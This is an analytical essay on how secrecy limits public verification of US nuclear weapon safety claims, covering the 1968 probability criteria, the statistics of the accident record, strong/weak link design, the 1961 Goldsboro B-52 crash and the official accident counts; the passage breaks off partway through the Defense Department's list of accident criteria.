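# Secrecy and the public verifiability of nuclear weapon safety claims

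## What a nuclear weapon safety claim says, and why the accident record cannot prove it

Nuclear weapon safety means preventing a weapon from exploding or scattering radioactive material when nobody has ordered its use. Specialists distinguish it from security, which means keeping unauthorised people from getting access to a weapon, and from control, which means keeping them from using it. The United States and Britain have told their publics for decades that their weapons are safe, but have kept secret most of the information citizens would need to check this: the designs, the test results, the studies of what a weapon does inside a burning aircraft and, for long stretches, the accident reports. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence now make safety claims in a similar way, publishing a conclusion and withholding part of the evidence.

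A safety claim is a statement that a weapon will not cause some specified harm, with or without a probability. In 1958 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff dismissed the risk of accidental detonation in a new type of weapon as a "negligible factor", and in August of that year an officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Both statements come from papers collected in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). The Archive is a research institute at George Washington University that obtains documents from the US government. In 1968 US officials set numerical limits, the strictest of which was one in a billion. The limits made the claim far more precise but no easier to check, since no accident record of realistic length comes close to showing a probability as low as one in a million.

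### The explosive, the core and the sealed pit

In the first stage of a nuclear weapon, a shell of chemical high explosive surrounds a core of fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium) called the pit. When the weapon works as intended, the shell detonates in a precisely timed pattern and squeezes the pit until a runaway nuclear chain reaction starts. A fire or crash can also set off the explosive. The explosive then squeezes the pit unevenly, and a well-designed weapon produces a chemical explosion that releases almost no nuclear energy.

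Early American bombs had a cruder and more obvious protection. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, describes how the crew carried the core as a separate capsule and usually inserted it in the bomb bay during flight. (Wolfgang is an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the safety of US nuclear weapons as complete systems.) If the aircraft crashed with the capsule out of the bomb, the high explosive might go off, but a nuclear explosion could not follow. However, capsules exposed workers to more radiation, were hard to keep track of, and could not be inserted into a missile warhead in flight. So from the late 1950s the United States moved to sealed-pit weapons, whose core sits permanently inside the high explosive.

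Richard Brodie wrote in a 1987 Sandia history, which the National Security Archive obtained, that the older kind of safety was achieved in a "visible and almost absolute manner". It was visible because anyone standing beside a capsule bomb could tell whether it was capable of a nuclear explosion. With sealed-pit weapons, safety came to depend on circuits and explosive geometry, which only people with access to the design could assess.

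Sealed pits also brought a second kind of harm, plutonium dispersal, into most accidents. If the high explosive detonates or the weapon burns, plutonium can spread over the surroundings without a nuclear explosion. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel of cleared experts under the physicist Sidney Drell, estimates that detonation of the explosive in one typical warhead could contaminate roughly a hundred square kilometres downwind, and a fire about one square kilometre. Detonation contaminates a larger area because it turns plutonium into micron-sized particles, which people can inhale. The risk also depends heavily on the type of explosive. Conventional high explosive can detonate on impact at about 100 miles an hour, which almost any air crash exceeds, while "insensitive" high explosive needs 1,200 to 1,300. As of 1990 there was no numerical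 limit on plutonium dispersal, so a weapon could meet every numerical safety criterion and still contaminate a town.

### The criteria of 1968

The numbers come from two communications that Carl Walske sent to the Atomic Energy Commission in March and April 1968. Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, the Defense Department's link to the Commission, which was the civilian agency that then built the weapons. The House Armed Services Committee panel printed the text.

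| Circumstances | What must not happen | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal environments, before launch | Premature nuclear detonation | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal environments, before launch | Premature nuclear detonation | 1 in 1,000,000 per accident or exposure |
| High explosive detonates from any one point | Nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT | 1 in 1,000,000 |

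Normal environments are the expected conditions of storage, transport and operation, and the weapon must still work after exposure to them. In an abnormal environment, such as a fuel fire, a crash, a lightning strike or a fall into the sea, the weapon no longer has to work, but it must not detonate. The last row of the table gives the requirement for one-point safety, which limits the chance of any appreciable nuclear yield once the explosive has gone off from a single point. Walske added that this property had to be inherent in the nuclear design, and so could not depend on a removable safing device.

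*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) gives an insider's account of how these figures were chosen. Stevens spent three decades on weapon safety, most of it at Sandia. A typical requirement before 1968 limited the chance of a premature detonation to one in a million, with no unit specified. Walske worried about how this might look. Read as a chance per weapon, it implied a national risk of about one in a hundred for a stockpile of some 10,000 weapons, which no official could have defended. Sandia's engineers replied that they had meant one in a million per accident involving one weapon. For everyday conditions, the parties then settled on one in a billion per weapon lifetime, or one in 100,000 across 10,000 weapons, which Walske judged politically tolerable. The one-in-a-billion figure was therefore based on how much risk a government could admit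 to, and the engineers had to meet it afterwards.

The one-point rule has a similar history. A 1963 requirement limited nuclear yield to four pounds if the explosive went off by any means other than the proper signals, and people generally took this to mean odds of one in a million. According to Stevens, the stated chance of nuclear yield from a detonation starting at one particular point later turned out to be about one in a thousand. A defender of the design could still reach one in a million by arguing that an accident had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a detonation at that point, and multiplying the two figures. The April 1968 wording ruled out this argument by applying the limit to a detonation at any point, assuming that the detonation had occurred. Stevens thought the episode showed a basic weakness of probabilistic risk assessment, which is that multiplying several estimates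 together hides the errors in each.

Wolfgang's restatement of the criteria and the National Security Archive's summary both use units that differ from those in Walske's text. Wolfgang applies the four-pound threshold to all detonations, and the Archive gives the standard as an annual risk for a stockpile of 10,000 or more weapons.

The text also covers less than a citizen might suppose from hearing that a weapon is safe to one in a million. It applies only to detonations caused by malfunctioning components when the weapon receives no input signals except specified ones, such as monitoring signals. It does not cover someone arming a bomb by mistake or in a fit of madness. The word "prevent" also has a technical meaning. In an October 1990 order, the Energy Department, which inherited the weapons from the Atomic Energy Commission, explained that preventing an event means minimising its possibility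 and "does not mean absolute assurance against" it.

### What 32 accidents can show

The Defense Department's best-known evidence for its safety claim is its accident record. Its *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*, current as of April 1981, lists 32 accidents and states that none produced even a partial nuclear detonation. The Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute repeated the statement in 1986 in material for a course on the medical effects of nuclear weapons, but that material drew on the Department's releases and on press reports, so the repetition is not independent evidence.

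How much should the record reassure anyone? Suppose that every accident carries the same chance *p* of a nuclear detonation and that the accidents are independent of one another. The chance of coming through *n* accidents without a detonation is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level of confidence, set this expression equal to 0.05 and solve:

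*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true chance were any higher, a record of this length would contain at least one detonation more than 95% of the time. This upper limit is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

With *n* = 32, the bound is about 9%. The accident record, taken alone, is therefore compatible with one accident in eleven ending in a nuclear explosion. Lowering the bound to Walske's one in a million would take about three million accidents without a detonation, and the United States had roughly one accident a year over the period of the list. For everyday conditions, a bound of one in a billion per weapon lifetime would require three billion lifetimes without a detonation, or the full lifetimes of 300,000 stockpiles of 10,000 weapons each.

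The 9% figure is an upper bound, and nobody at Sandia thought it was the true one. But the record also does little to distinguish a weapon that meets the criterion from one that is a thousand times worse and detonates in one accident out of a thousand. The first would survive 32 accidents without detonating practically every time, and the second would do so about 97% of the time. The clean record therefore shifts the odds between them by only about 3%, so a person who began undecided should remain undecided. Even if the chance of detonation were one in fifty per accident, a run of 32 accidents without a detonation would be slightly more likely than not.

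The formula overstates what the record can show because it treats the accidents as repeated trials of one experiment, which they were not. At least 14 of the 32 entries describe events in which no weapon had a nuclear core in place, so a nuclear detonation was impossible for reasons that have no bearing on sealed-pit weapons. Excluding those entries leaves at most 18 relevant accidents and raises the bound to about 15%. The accidents also involved different weapons in different circumstances, and by 1981 most of the aircraft and missiles in the list had left the inventory. The fact that an obsolete bomb did not produce a nuclear detonation in a runway fire is weak evidence about the safety of a modern warhead on a submarine.

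One objection is that several accidents involved more than one weapon, and Walske's criterion counts exposures of individual warheads as well as accidents. But even a hundred exposures would only lower the bound to about 3%, and four bombs in the same crash are hardly independent trials. A better objection is that engineers who take a damaged bomb apart can see which safety devices held and how much margin was left, which could teach them more than the count alone. But this sort of information goes into a secret report, and the public gets only the count.

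### The design case: strong links and weak links

If the accident record cannot prove a safety claim, the evidence has to come from design analysis and component tests. Sandia developed the American safety design in 1972, and it entered the stockpile in 1977. Its main idea is to put the electrical parts that are critical for detonation inside a barrier that keeps out stray energy. The only openings in the barrier have switches across them, called strong links. One closes only on a specific coded input from the operator, and the other only when it senses conditions that match the weapon's proper flight, such as a certain trajectory or spin. Designers build both to stay open through a wide range of shocks, fires and electrical faults.

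A long enough fire will defeat both strong links, however, so the weapon also has a weak link. This is a part the weapon cannot detonate without, such as a capacitor, which is designed to fail early and permanently. Wolfgang compares the strong links to a combination lock and a padlock, and the weak link to an ice-cream bar, all in the same fire. The ice cream melts, disabling the weapon, long before the locks soften. Engineers call this the thermal race, and in every weapon the weak link must fail before the strong links do.

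The House Armed Services Committee panel reported that tests and analysis gave confidence that one strong link would fail less than once in a thousand times across a very broad range of accidents. Two independent links in series would then both fail less than once in a million times. Splitting the requirement this way makes testing feasible. By the formula above, about 3,000 trials without a failure would support one in a thousand at 95% confidence, whereas supporting one in a million directly would take about three million. Wolfgang calls systems that must be tested directly to one in a million "almost impossible to verify", because the tests would use far more parts than the weapons programme would ever produce.

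This calculation holds only if the two links fail independently. Suppose one accident in 10,000 defeats both at once, for example because a crushing blow is followed by a current through the wreckage and the weak link survives. The chance of failure is then at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit, even if each link passes all its own tests. Testing the links separately cannot reveal this problem, so someone has to think of the accident first, and people do not always do so. In December 1964, a B-58 bomber slid off an icy runway in Indiana and burned. Its bombs went through extreme cold followed by intense heat, a sequence that, according to Wolfgang, the designers had not anticipated.

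This is an argument for designing around general principles, as Sandia later did, instead of a list of imagined accidents. A melted electrical component stays melted whatever caused the fire, and physical reasoning of this sort can justify much smaller probabilities than counting accidents can. I find no source that disputes this. But the reasoning cannot prove the final number. The House panel, whose members had seen the classified analyses, concluded that it remains physically impossible to confirm risks of one in a million or one in a billion for all contingencies. They still thought the comparisons were worth making to find and remove the largest dangers.

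### Who may see the evidence

The case for safety consists of drawings, test data, computer models and a good deal of judgement, and US law protects most of it more strictly than other military secrets.

The strictest category is Restricted Data. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to generate energy, unless the government has specifically released the data. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, without an official having to judge it dangerous. Formerly Restricted Data is still secret, despite its name. It consists of information that mainly concerns the military use of weapons, such as stockpile numbers and storage sites, and that the nuclear and defence authorities have agreed to handle in much the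 same way as other defence secrets. Ordinary classification (Confidential, Secret, Top Secret) rests on a presidential order and requires an official to judge that disclosure would damage national security. Material classified this way becomes public by default after 25 years, subject to exemptions, whereas the two nuclear categories have no automatic release date.

Accident data can also fall under the strictest rule. The Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, a compendium for commanders that replaced a March 1966 edition, is stamped Restricted Data on its first page. Stevens lists the Walske letter, which set out the safety standard, as a document that the government declassified only later.

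People without authorised access have two main ways to obtain such papers. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone may request records, and an agency that refuses must cite an exemption. Classified information is exempt, as is information protected by another statute, such as the Atomic Energy Act. The requester can challenge a refusal in court. Under mandatory declassification review, a requester names a particular document and the agency must examine whether it still needs protection. Appeals stay within the executive branch. Under both routes, agencies commonly redact documents, removing passages before release. The National Security Archive used declassification review to obtain Brodie's history and a Sandia safety survey of February 1959. It published them in June 2014, 27 and 55 years after they were written, both with passages missing. In Joint Chiefs papers from 1958, the Archive's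 editors noticed redactions where the missing word appeared to be "sealed-pit", although the same term was left uncensored elsewhere in those documents.

Cleared reviewers, outside experts whom the government allows to see the secret material, can check much more than the public can, but they cannot share everything they learn. One of the House panel's three questions was whether the weapons then deployed or planned met the safety criteria, and the panel put its weapon-by-weapon answer in a separate section classified as Secret Restricted Data. Stevens wrote two versions of his history and recommended the classified one to readers with access, because it gave the outcomes of certain contentious events that the other left out.

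Overseers, the officials and bodies with a duty to supervise the programme, have the best formal access to evidence. A president can ask for anything, and congressional committees with the right clearances can receive the full reports. But overseers may not have seen the evidence they are entitled to see. According to the National Security Archive, when Eisenhower and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs spoke optimistically about weapon safety to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, neither knew that sealed-pit weapons with new safety problems were entering the arsenal. The laboratories also had trouble getting evidence. The armed services were reluctant to provide accident data for the 1959 survey, which recommended that the Defense Department set up a channel to report all accidents and incidents to the agency that designed the bombs.

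## The Goldsboro bomber crash of 1961

In 1958 the Joint Chiefs called accidental detonation a "negligible factor". They reasoned that a sealed-pit weapon would detonate only after four separate control mechanisms had operated, and that various safety controls kept this from happening by chance. On 29 August of that year, an officer briefed President Eisenhower on how Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber force, would operate with the new weapons. He said the probability of accidental detonation "approaches zero", but limited this estimate to a weapon "with proper safety controls". According to the National Security Archive, one of the Chiefs' papers required part of the command to stay on continual alert, "fully armed".

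The Chiefs' argument from four mechanisms, like the later argument from two strong links, holds only if no single event can defeat several safeguards together. Sandia's survey of February 1959 put the chance of a spontaneous detonation, excluding human error, at one in a hundred million, though its author wrote that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". That same month General Thomas Power, who commanded Strategic Air Command, called an accidental detonation "extremely remote", partly because of the mechanical and electrical controls in the cockpit. Less than two years later, one of his bombers broke up in the air, and the breakup defeated most of the controls on its bombs at once.

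### The crash and the arming sequence

The aircraft was a B-52G on airborne alert from Seymour Johnson Air Force Base, near Goldsboro, North Carolina, carrying two Mark 39 Mod 2 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about 3.8 megatons. H. D. Bickelman of Sandia reached the base with a team of weapon specialists on the night of the crash. In *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*, Bickelman (1961) reports that a tanker crew noticed a fuel leak in the bomber's right wing while refuelling it over the Atlantic. The leak grew until the bomber lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in two minutes. The pilot lost control while preparing to land, in the first hour of 24 January 1961, and ordered the crew to bail out. Three of the eight men died. The survivors told investigators that when they jumped, both bombs were still on board and all the switches were at "safe". The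 aircraft broke up at around 9,000 feet, and the bombs fell out separately.

On a wartime mission, a Mark 39 would have gone through these steps:

1. The pilot sets a readiness switch, the T-380. The navigator can then use a control box, the T-249, to send a 28-volt signal to the bomb, which turns the bomb's own arm/safe switch (the MC-772) from "safe" to "arm". The crew also pulls out the bomb's safing pins with a lanyard that runs to the cockpit.
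2. As the bomb leaves the aircraft, rods slide out of it. A small generator sends a pulse that fires a low-voltage battery and starts a 42-second timer, and a parachute opens.
3. Once the bomb has fallen far enough, a pressure switch closes and passes current to the arm/safe switch. If that switch is at "arm", the current continues to a second, rotary switch and turns it, which connects the high-voltage supply to the firing set.
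4. When the timer runs out, it fires a high-voltage battery, which charges the firing set.
5. On impact, a device in the nose triggers the firing set, and the firing set detonates the high explosive.

Only the first step depends on human decisions. The other four follow automatically when the bomb falls with its pins out, and their main purpose is to give the aircraft time to get away.

Weapon 1 went through nearly all of this. The break-up pulled out its safing pins. The pin holes were undamaged, so Bickelman inferred that the pins had slid out much as they would have in a deliberate release. The rods came out, the low-voltage battery fired, the parachute opened, the pressure switch closed all its contacts, and the timer ran to the end and fired the high-voltage battery. The bomb landed upright, with its nose 18 inches into the soil and its parachute in the trees. Bickelman concluded that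 the arm/safe switch, which was still at "safe", had prevented a detonation.

Weapon 2 left the aircraft later, and its parachute did not open. Its timer had run for only 12 to 15 seconds when it hit the ground, so the high-voltage battery never fired. Bickelman estimated from the 12 seconds that the bomb had come free at 2,000 to 3,000 feet. This is consistent with the distance an object falls from rest, ½*gt*², which is about 2,300 feet in 12 seconds. Even a free fall from 9,000 feet takes only about 24 seconds, far less than the timer needed. Without its parachute, the bomb could not have completed its firing sequence from the height of the break-up, whatever the position of its switch.

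The switch nevertheless alarmed the men who dug it out of the mud, because its indicator read "arm". When investigators took it apart, they found that the impact had separated its rotating contacts from the shaft that drives them. Bickelman concluded that the contacts had never moved to the armed position. The bomb had also left a crater five feet deep and about nine feet across, so people at the site first thought its high explosive had gone off, but the recovered parts showed that it had not. The government never recovered the bomb's thermonuclear second stage and bought an easement that forbids deep digging at the spot.

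The table combines Bickelman's findings with those of the Atomic Energy Commission's official observer, Ross Speer.

| Component | Weapon 1 | Weapon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arming rods | Pulled | Pulled |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Pressure switch | All contacts closed | Two contacts closed |
| 42-second timer | Ran to the end | Stopped after 12 to 15 seconds |
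| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/safe switch (MC-772) | Safe | Indicator at "arm", contacts never armed |
| Rotary switch | Safe | Destroyed on impact |
| Firing set | Not charged | Not charged |

Several later summaries confuse the arm/safe switch in the bomb with the T-249 control box in the aircraft. The National Security Archive's 2014 posting credits a "T-249 Arm/Safe switch" with preventing the explosion, and National Security Archive (2022) also places the T-249 in the weapon. Bickelman distinguished the two. The T-249 was in the navigator's compartment, which burned, and investigators found only some pieces of the boxes, whose condition they could not determine. He inferred from the state of the bombs that the T-249 and the readiness switch had been at "safe", and called this a "logical assumption". The evidence for the bomb's own switch was much better, because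 specialists had the switch itself to examine.

### How close Weapon 1 came

Bickelman wrote in his summary that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally and that the weapons had created no hazard. Parker Jones, who supervised Sandia's nuclear weapon safety department, reviewed the accident again in October 1969. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* reports that Jones instead concluded that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch" had stood between the country and a major catastrophe, and that the Mark 39 was not safe enough for airborne alert. Of the four safety mechanisms he counted, one did not work in the air and the bomber's break-up had disabled two more.

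The two men agreed on what had happened inside the bomb but interpreted it differently. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) partly transcribes a film that Sandia made for its own staff, in which one of the laboratory's safety engineers described both interpretations. Some people could say that the bomb "worked exactly like designed", and others that all but one switch had operated. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thought the film was hard to dismiss because it came from weapon engineers talking to each other.

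Bickelman's reading is correct about one component. The arm/safe switch was supposed to stay at "safe" unless the crew turned it, and it did. But a safety claim concerns what the whole weapon does in an accident, and one surviving barrier is poor support for a claim that had rested on four control mechanisms. Jones's most useful observation was that a B-52 breaking up in flight is likely to release its bombs in "a near normal fashion". If so, the devices that respond to a normal release will operate, as they did in Weapon 1, and offer no protection against this kind of accident.

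Bickelman's colleagues were not entirely reassured at the time either. In a second Sandia report of February 1961, J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland warned that the pins and lanyards could not be relied on to stop the sequence from starting in such an accident. The lanyard was meant to let the crew pull the pins from the cockpit, but the disintegrating aircraft had pulled them instead. De Montmollin and Hoagland urged the rapid completion of a modification called Alt 197, which fitted a new arm/safe switch that also kept the low-voltage battery from firing while the switch was set to "safe". The modification had been approved in January 1960, but neither Goldsboro bomb had received it. According to Stevens's history, the military then took the remaining unmodified bombs off alert until technicians could convert them. This suggests that the military did not consider the existing safeguards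 sufficient.

Michael Maggelet, who has compiled declassified records of nuclear weapon accidents, makes the most detailed argument that the accident was not a near miss. In *goldsboro 19 steps away from detonation*, Maggelet (2013) calls it a case of "unfounded hysteria". He points out that arming the bomb required power from the aircraft at a particular voltage and for a particular time, and that two crew members had to act to supply it. A physics forum thread, SW VandeCarr's *Atom bomb nearly exploded over North Carolina in 1961*, reproduces more of his text. In that text, he counts at least 19 checklist steps before a crew could arm and drop the weapon, and names three switches that he believes protected Weapon 1: the arm/safe switch, the pressure switch (which he calls the trajectory arm switch) and the rotary switch.

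Maggelet is right about Weapon 2, which had no high voltage and could not have fired. The 1961 reports contradict him on Weapon 1. Bickelman and Speer both found all the contacts of its pressure switch closed, so that switch was no longer a barrier. The rotary switch had stayed at "safe", but a 1968 Sandia history of the Mark 39 explains that it gets its current through the arm/safe switch. If the arm/safe switch had been at "arm", the rotary switch would have turned as well. The arm/safe switch was therefore the only one of Maggelet's three barriers that still gave independent protection. The 19 steps describe how a crew arms the bomb on purpose, and a stray current would not necessarily follow that sequence.

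The risk of a nuclear detonation therefore depends on how likely it was that a stray current would turn the arm/safe switch before the bomb came free. Jones thought it credible that a short circuit could reach the arming line as the aircraft broke up. Brodie, in his 1987 history, argued that stray voltage could not be ruled out for this design in a bad enough accident, because any source of 28 volts could turn the switch and the wire leading to it might be tens of feet long. He concluded that if the switch in Weapon 1 had operated inadvertently before the break-up, a nuclear detonation would have followed.

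One of the engineers in Sandia's film mentioned thirty-odd incidents in which switches of this type had operated inadvertently. He did not say how often the switches had been exposed to the risk, so the failure rate cannot be calculated. At the limit of one in a million per accident that the government adopted in 1968, however, thirty inadvertent operations would imply about thirty million exposures. Some of the incidents may have been mistakes by crews or maintenance workers, which would have little bearing on the risk when a bomber breaks up in flight, but even one or two electrical faults among them would be hard to reconcile with one in a million.

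The bombs in another crash, in California a few weeks after Goldsboro, had the new switch, which was meant to keep the low-voltage battery from firing. In one bomb the battery fired anyway. According to the Defense Atomic Support Agency's compendium, the impact probably caused a short circuit that let the generator's pulse bypass the switch. This happened on the ground and did not involve the arming line, so it is not the accident Jones had in mind, but it does show that crash damage could route current around a safety switch.

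Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, described the danger more vividly at a meeting of defence and State Department officials in January 1963, while arguing against giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. According to the notes, he said that in two crashes, in North Carolina and Texas, a nuclear explosion was averted by "literally the failure of two wires to cross". This fairly describes the short circuit that Jones later identified for Weapon 1, provided the wires crossed before the bomb left the aircraft. It fits the Texas crash less well. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) identifies that crash as the loss of a B-47 near Abilene in 1958, in which the high explosive of a Mark 39 did detonate. The main protection against a nuclear explosion there was the geometry of the explosive and the core. The notes also include the phrase "the slightest margin of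 chance", which expresses a belief about a probability that nobody had measured.

Weapon 1 had one independent barrier left, of a kind that engineers knew could fail. If it had failed at the wrong moment, the bomb would almost certainly have exploded with its full yield. Nobody knows how probable such a failure was, but nothing in the reports supports a figure that "approaches zero". The evidence therefore supports a narrower statement than either "one step from disaster" or "not close at all".

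### What outsiders could know, and when

The Air Force told local newspapers at once that the aircraft had carried two nuclear weapons, that both were safe and that there was no radiological hazard. National papers described the bombs as "unarmed" and warned people to keep away because of the conventional explosive. According to Bickelman, the local papers ran some human interest stories on the second day and then dropped the subject. He thought the Air Force had handled the publicity very competently.

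When the Air Force stated that both weapons were safe, it was guessing about Weapon 2, which was still buried somewhere under a field. On Wednesday 25 January, people at the site still believed that the bomb's explosive had detonated. Investigators did not definitely locate it until late on Friday, three days after the crash, and could not examine its parts until the following morning. The claim turned out to be true in the sense that neither bomb produced a nuclear explosion or contaminated the area.

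Outsiders could also easily misunderstand the word "unarmed". It was accurate, since the crew had not armed the bombs, but it did not reveal that Weapon 1 had completed nearly every automatic step towards a detonation. An account in *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen* calls the bombs "unarmed" and "without nuclear capsule", which suggests that their cores had been removed. A note on the same page says they were most likely sealed-pit weapons, which never had a capsule to remove. Local people could not have judged the risk beforehand either. According to National Geographic's *Remembering the night two atomic bombs fell—on North Carolina*, Goldsboro residents had no idea that their base had joined the airborne alert.

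Overseers quickly learned much more than outsiders did. Bickelman and Speer left for Washington on the Sunday after the crash and briefed the general in charge of military applications at the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Secretary's atomic energy office. Bickelman's written report went out in 21 copies. Outsiders had to piece together the same information from the following disclosures.

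| Date | What outsiders could read | What it confirmed or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| January 1961 | Air Force statements to the press | Confirmed that two nuclear weapons had been on board; described both as safe |
| 1962 | *Kill and Overkill*, a book by the physicist Ralph Lapp | Reported a near-detonation, but with one bomb instead of two and a yield of 24 megatons |
| By March 2013 | Atomic Energy Commission and bomb-disposal reports, in a book by Maggelet and James Oskins | Gave the state of individual components; showed that Weapon 2's switch was electrically open |
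| By September 2013 | Notes of McNamara's remarks of January 1963, which the National Security Archive had posted | Confirmed that a Secretary of Defense had considered it a near miss |
| September 2013 | Jones's memo of 1969 | Confirmed Lapp's main point; corrected his yield |
| June 2014 | The report by de Montmollin and Hoagland, heavily excised | Described what had happened to each bomb |
| 2021 | A much fuller version of that report, and Bickelman's | Gave the sequence step by step; confirmed that the arm/safe switch had stopped Weapon 1 |

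The claim that the bomb had gone through five of its six interlocking safety devices probably comes from Lapp's book. Maggelet complains that people repeated it for decades. Jones wrote his memo as comments on Lapp's page. He objected to details, including Lapp's figure for the yield, which was about six times too high, but he agreed with Lapp's main point that a single switch had prevented a catastrophe.

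This makes it hard to say when the public learned about Goldsboro. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that information on how close the bombs came to detonating was classified until 2013. In Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013), the veteran arms control analyst Michael Krepon saw "nothing new" in that year's coverage. Each has a point, because an attentive person could have read the story in 1962 but could not have told whether Lapp was right. Anyone who did know could have dismissed him over his megatonnage figure. When the Guardian published the memo, it wrote that the government had many times denied that safety flaws in its arsenal had put American lives at risk, a line that Connecticut Public (2013) repeated. The memo, which Schlosser obtained through the Freedom of Information Act, gave the public a responsible official's account 44 years after he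 wrote it and 52 years after the crash.

Outsiders made mistakes even when they had the documents. Lawfare's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"* summarised Jones's memo but still gave the yield as 24 megatons, the figure Jones had written to correct. The Guardian, quoted in Truthdig's *When the Eastern Seaboard Nearly Became a Fallout Zone*, reported that three of the four safety mechanisms failed to operate properly, although one of the three had no function in the air.

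After the excised Sandia report was released in June 2014, the National Security Archive's editor, who had long experience with such papers, mistakenly took it to imply that Weapon 2 had come closest to detonating. News sites repeated the error, and Boing Boing's *new truths revealed about 1961* (2014) still carries the claim that the bomb could have exploded if the impact had not damaged its switch contacts. Even with undamaged contacts, it could not have exploded, because its high-voltage battery had never fired. Schlosser pointed out the error, and the Archive corrected its posting within two days. A reader who knows only that a switch on Weapon 2 read "arm" will naturally think it was the more dangerous bomb. Understanding why it was not requires knowing the whole sequence, and the government had cut much of the detail from the report.

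Insiders also made errors. Brodie's history, a secret document by a Sandia engineer with access to the files, states that the explosive in Weapon 2 detonated on impact, which Bickelman had ruled out in February 1961. Wellerstein repeated the mistake in 2013 because Brodie was the best source he had. An official Strategic Air Command history of 1988 claimed that the alert operation had no incidents until 1966. Secrecy may not be the only reason for these errors, but few people could check them against a report that exists in only 21 copies.

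Each release from 2013 onwards followed a Freedom of Information Act request. Schlosser requested the memo, another request led to the excised report, and Government Attic, a website that collects such documents, requested the 2021 versions. The Energy Department stamped Bickelman's report as confirmed unclassified on 30 September 2014, about seven years before the public could read it. Two passages in its section on Weapon 2 are still blank, under the exemption for information that another statute protects. The department also removed much of the section on Goldsboro from Stevens's history when it released the history to the National Security Archive.

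## The official record of nuclear weapon accidents

The engineers who designed American nuclear weapons did not automatically learn what happened to them in service. The armed services handled the bombs and wrote the accident reports, while Sandia worked for the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Carl Carlson, the young Sandia physicist who apparently drafted the safety survey of February 1959, had to collect his accident data from what the National Security Archive calls "recalcitrant armed services". He was trying to weigh dangers as different as the launch of an armed bomb, an "overzealous" officer and a spontaneous detonation, which was hard to do without the services' figures on how often crews dropped, burned or mishandled bombs.

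Carlson recommended that the Defense Department create a channel for reporting accidents and incidents to the Commission and adopt one uniform policy for all hazards. The Archive's editor did not know whether or when the Pentagon created the channel. Sandia got access to major crashes, and its specialists reached Goldsboro on the night of the accident, but Carlson had also asked for reports of incidents. Designers can learn a lot from minor incidents, such as a switch that turns by itself on the ground, because they happen more often than crashes and usually leave the parts intact.

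The survey also suggests why the services might have preferred to say little about accidents. Carlson warned that a nuclear disaster could produce "public and diplomatic reactions leading to disastrous curtailment of military readiness". He meant an actual detonation, but news of lesser accidents could have had a similar, milder effect. In March 1958, soon after a nuclear mishap at an American air base in Sidi Slimane, Morocco, a political adviser at the US European Command wrote in a secret letter that accidents would "naturally increase" as nuclear stockpiles filled Western Europe.

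### How many accidents

The public got its first official list of nuclear weapon accidents in 1968. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) counts 17 accidents in it ("broken arrow" is the military code for a nuclear weapon accident). The Air Force released 26 accident summaries in 1977. In September 1980, a Titan II missile exploded in its silo at Damascus, Arkansas. According to *Document Friday* (2013), on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, the explosion led the Defense Department to prepare the list of 32 accidents. Researchers for the list went through the records of the military services and the Energy Department in December 1980 and January 1981.

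Internal counts were much higher. The counts Eric Schlosser obtained for the years up to 1968 include hundreds of incidents and more than a thousand weapons. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study for a minimum of 1,200 weapons. It is a secondary source and not a careful one, since it gives the number of officially confirmed accidents as both 32 and 33. The Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group under a retired admiral, reprinted the official list with comments in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981). That publication also quotes a Newsweek report that President Kennedy, who took office four days before the Goldsboro crash, learned of more than 60 accidents since the Second World War.

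| Count | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's briefing, according to Newsweek | 1945 to early 1961 | More than 60 accidents |
| Study from the 1970s | 1950 to 1968 | At least 1,200 weapons in incidents |
| Defense Department, 1968 | To 1968 | 17 accidents |
| Air Force, 1977 | From 1950 | 26 accidents |
| Defense Department, 1981 | 1950 to 1980 | 32 accidents |

The entries in the 1981 list up to 1968 mention about 45 weapons, so the internal study found more than 25 times as many. "Incident" is a much wider term than "accident", however, so the difference does not prove that the Department hid hundreds of accidents. The Navy's 1978 rules, which the Center for Defense Information printed, had one code name for accidents, another (Bent Spear) for "significant incidents" and a third (Dull Sword) for all lesser incidents. A count that included Dull Swords would contain many routine problems.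 The 1981 list is easier to compare with Kennedy's briefing, because both are supposed to count accidents. The list has only 21 entries up to and including Goldsboro, about a third of the number Kennedy reportedly heard. But Kennedy's number is second-hand, and whoever briefed him may have used a looser definition.

### What the public list left out

The Department of Defense defined an accident as an unexpected event that involved nuclear weapons or their components and had at least one of six results:

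- an accidental or unauthorised launch or use that could create a risk of war
- a nuclear detonation
- a non-nuclear detonation or the burning of a weapon or radioactive component
- radioactive contamination
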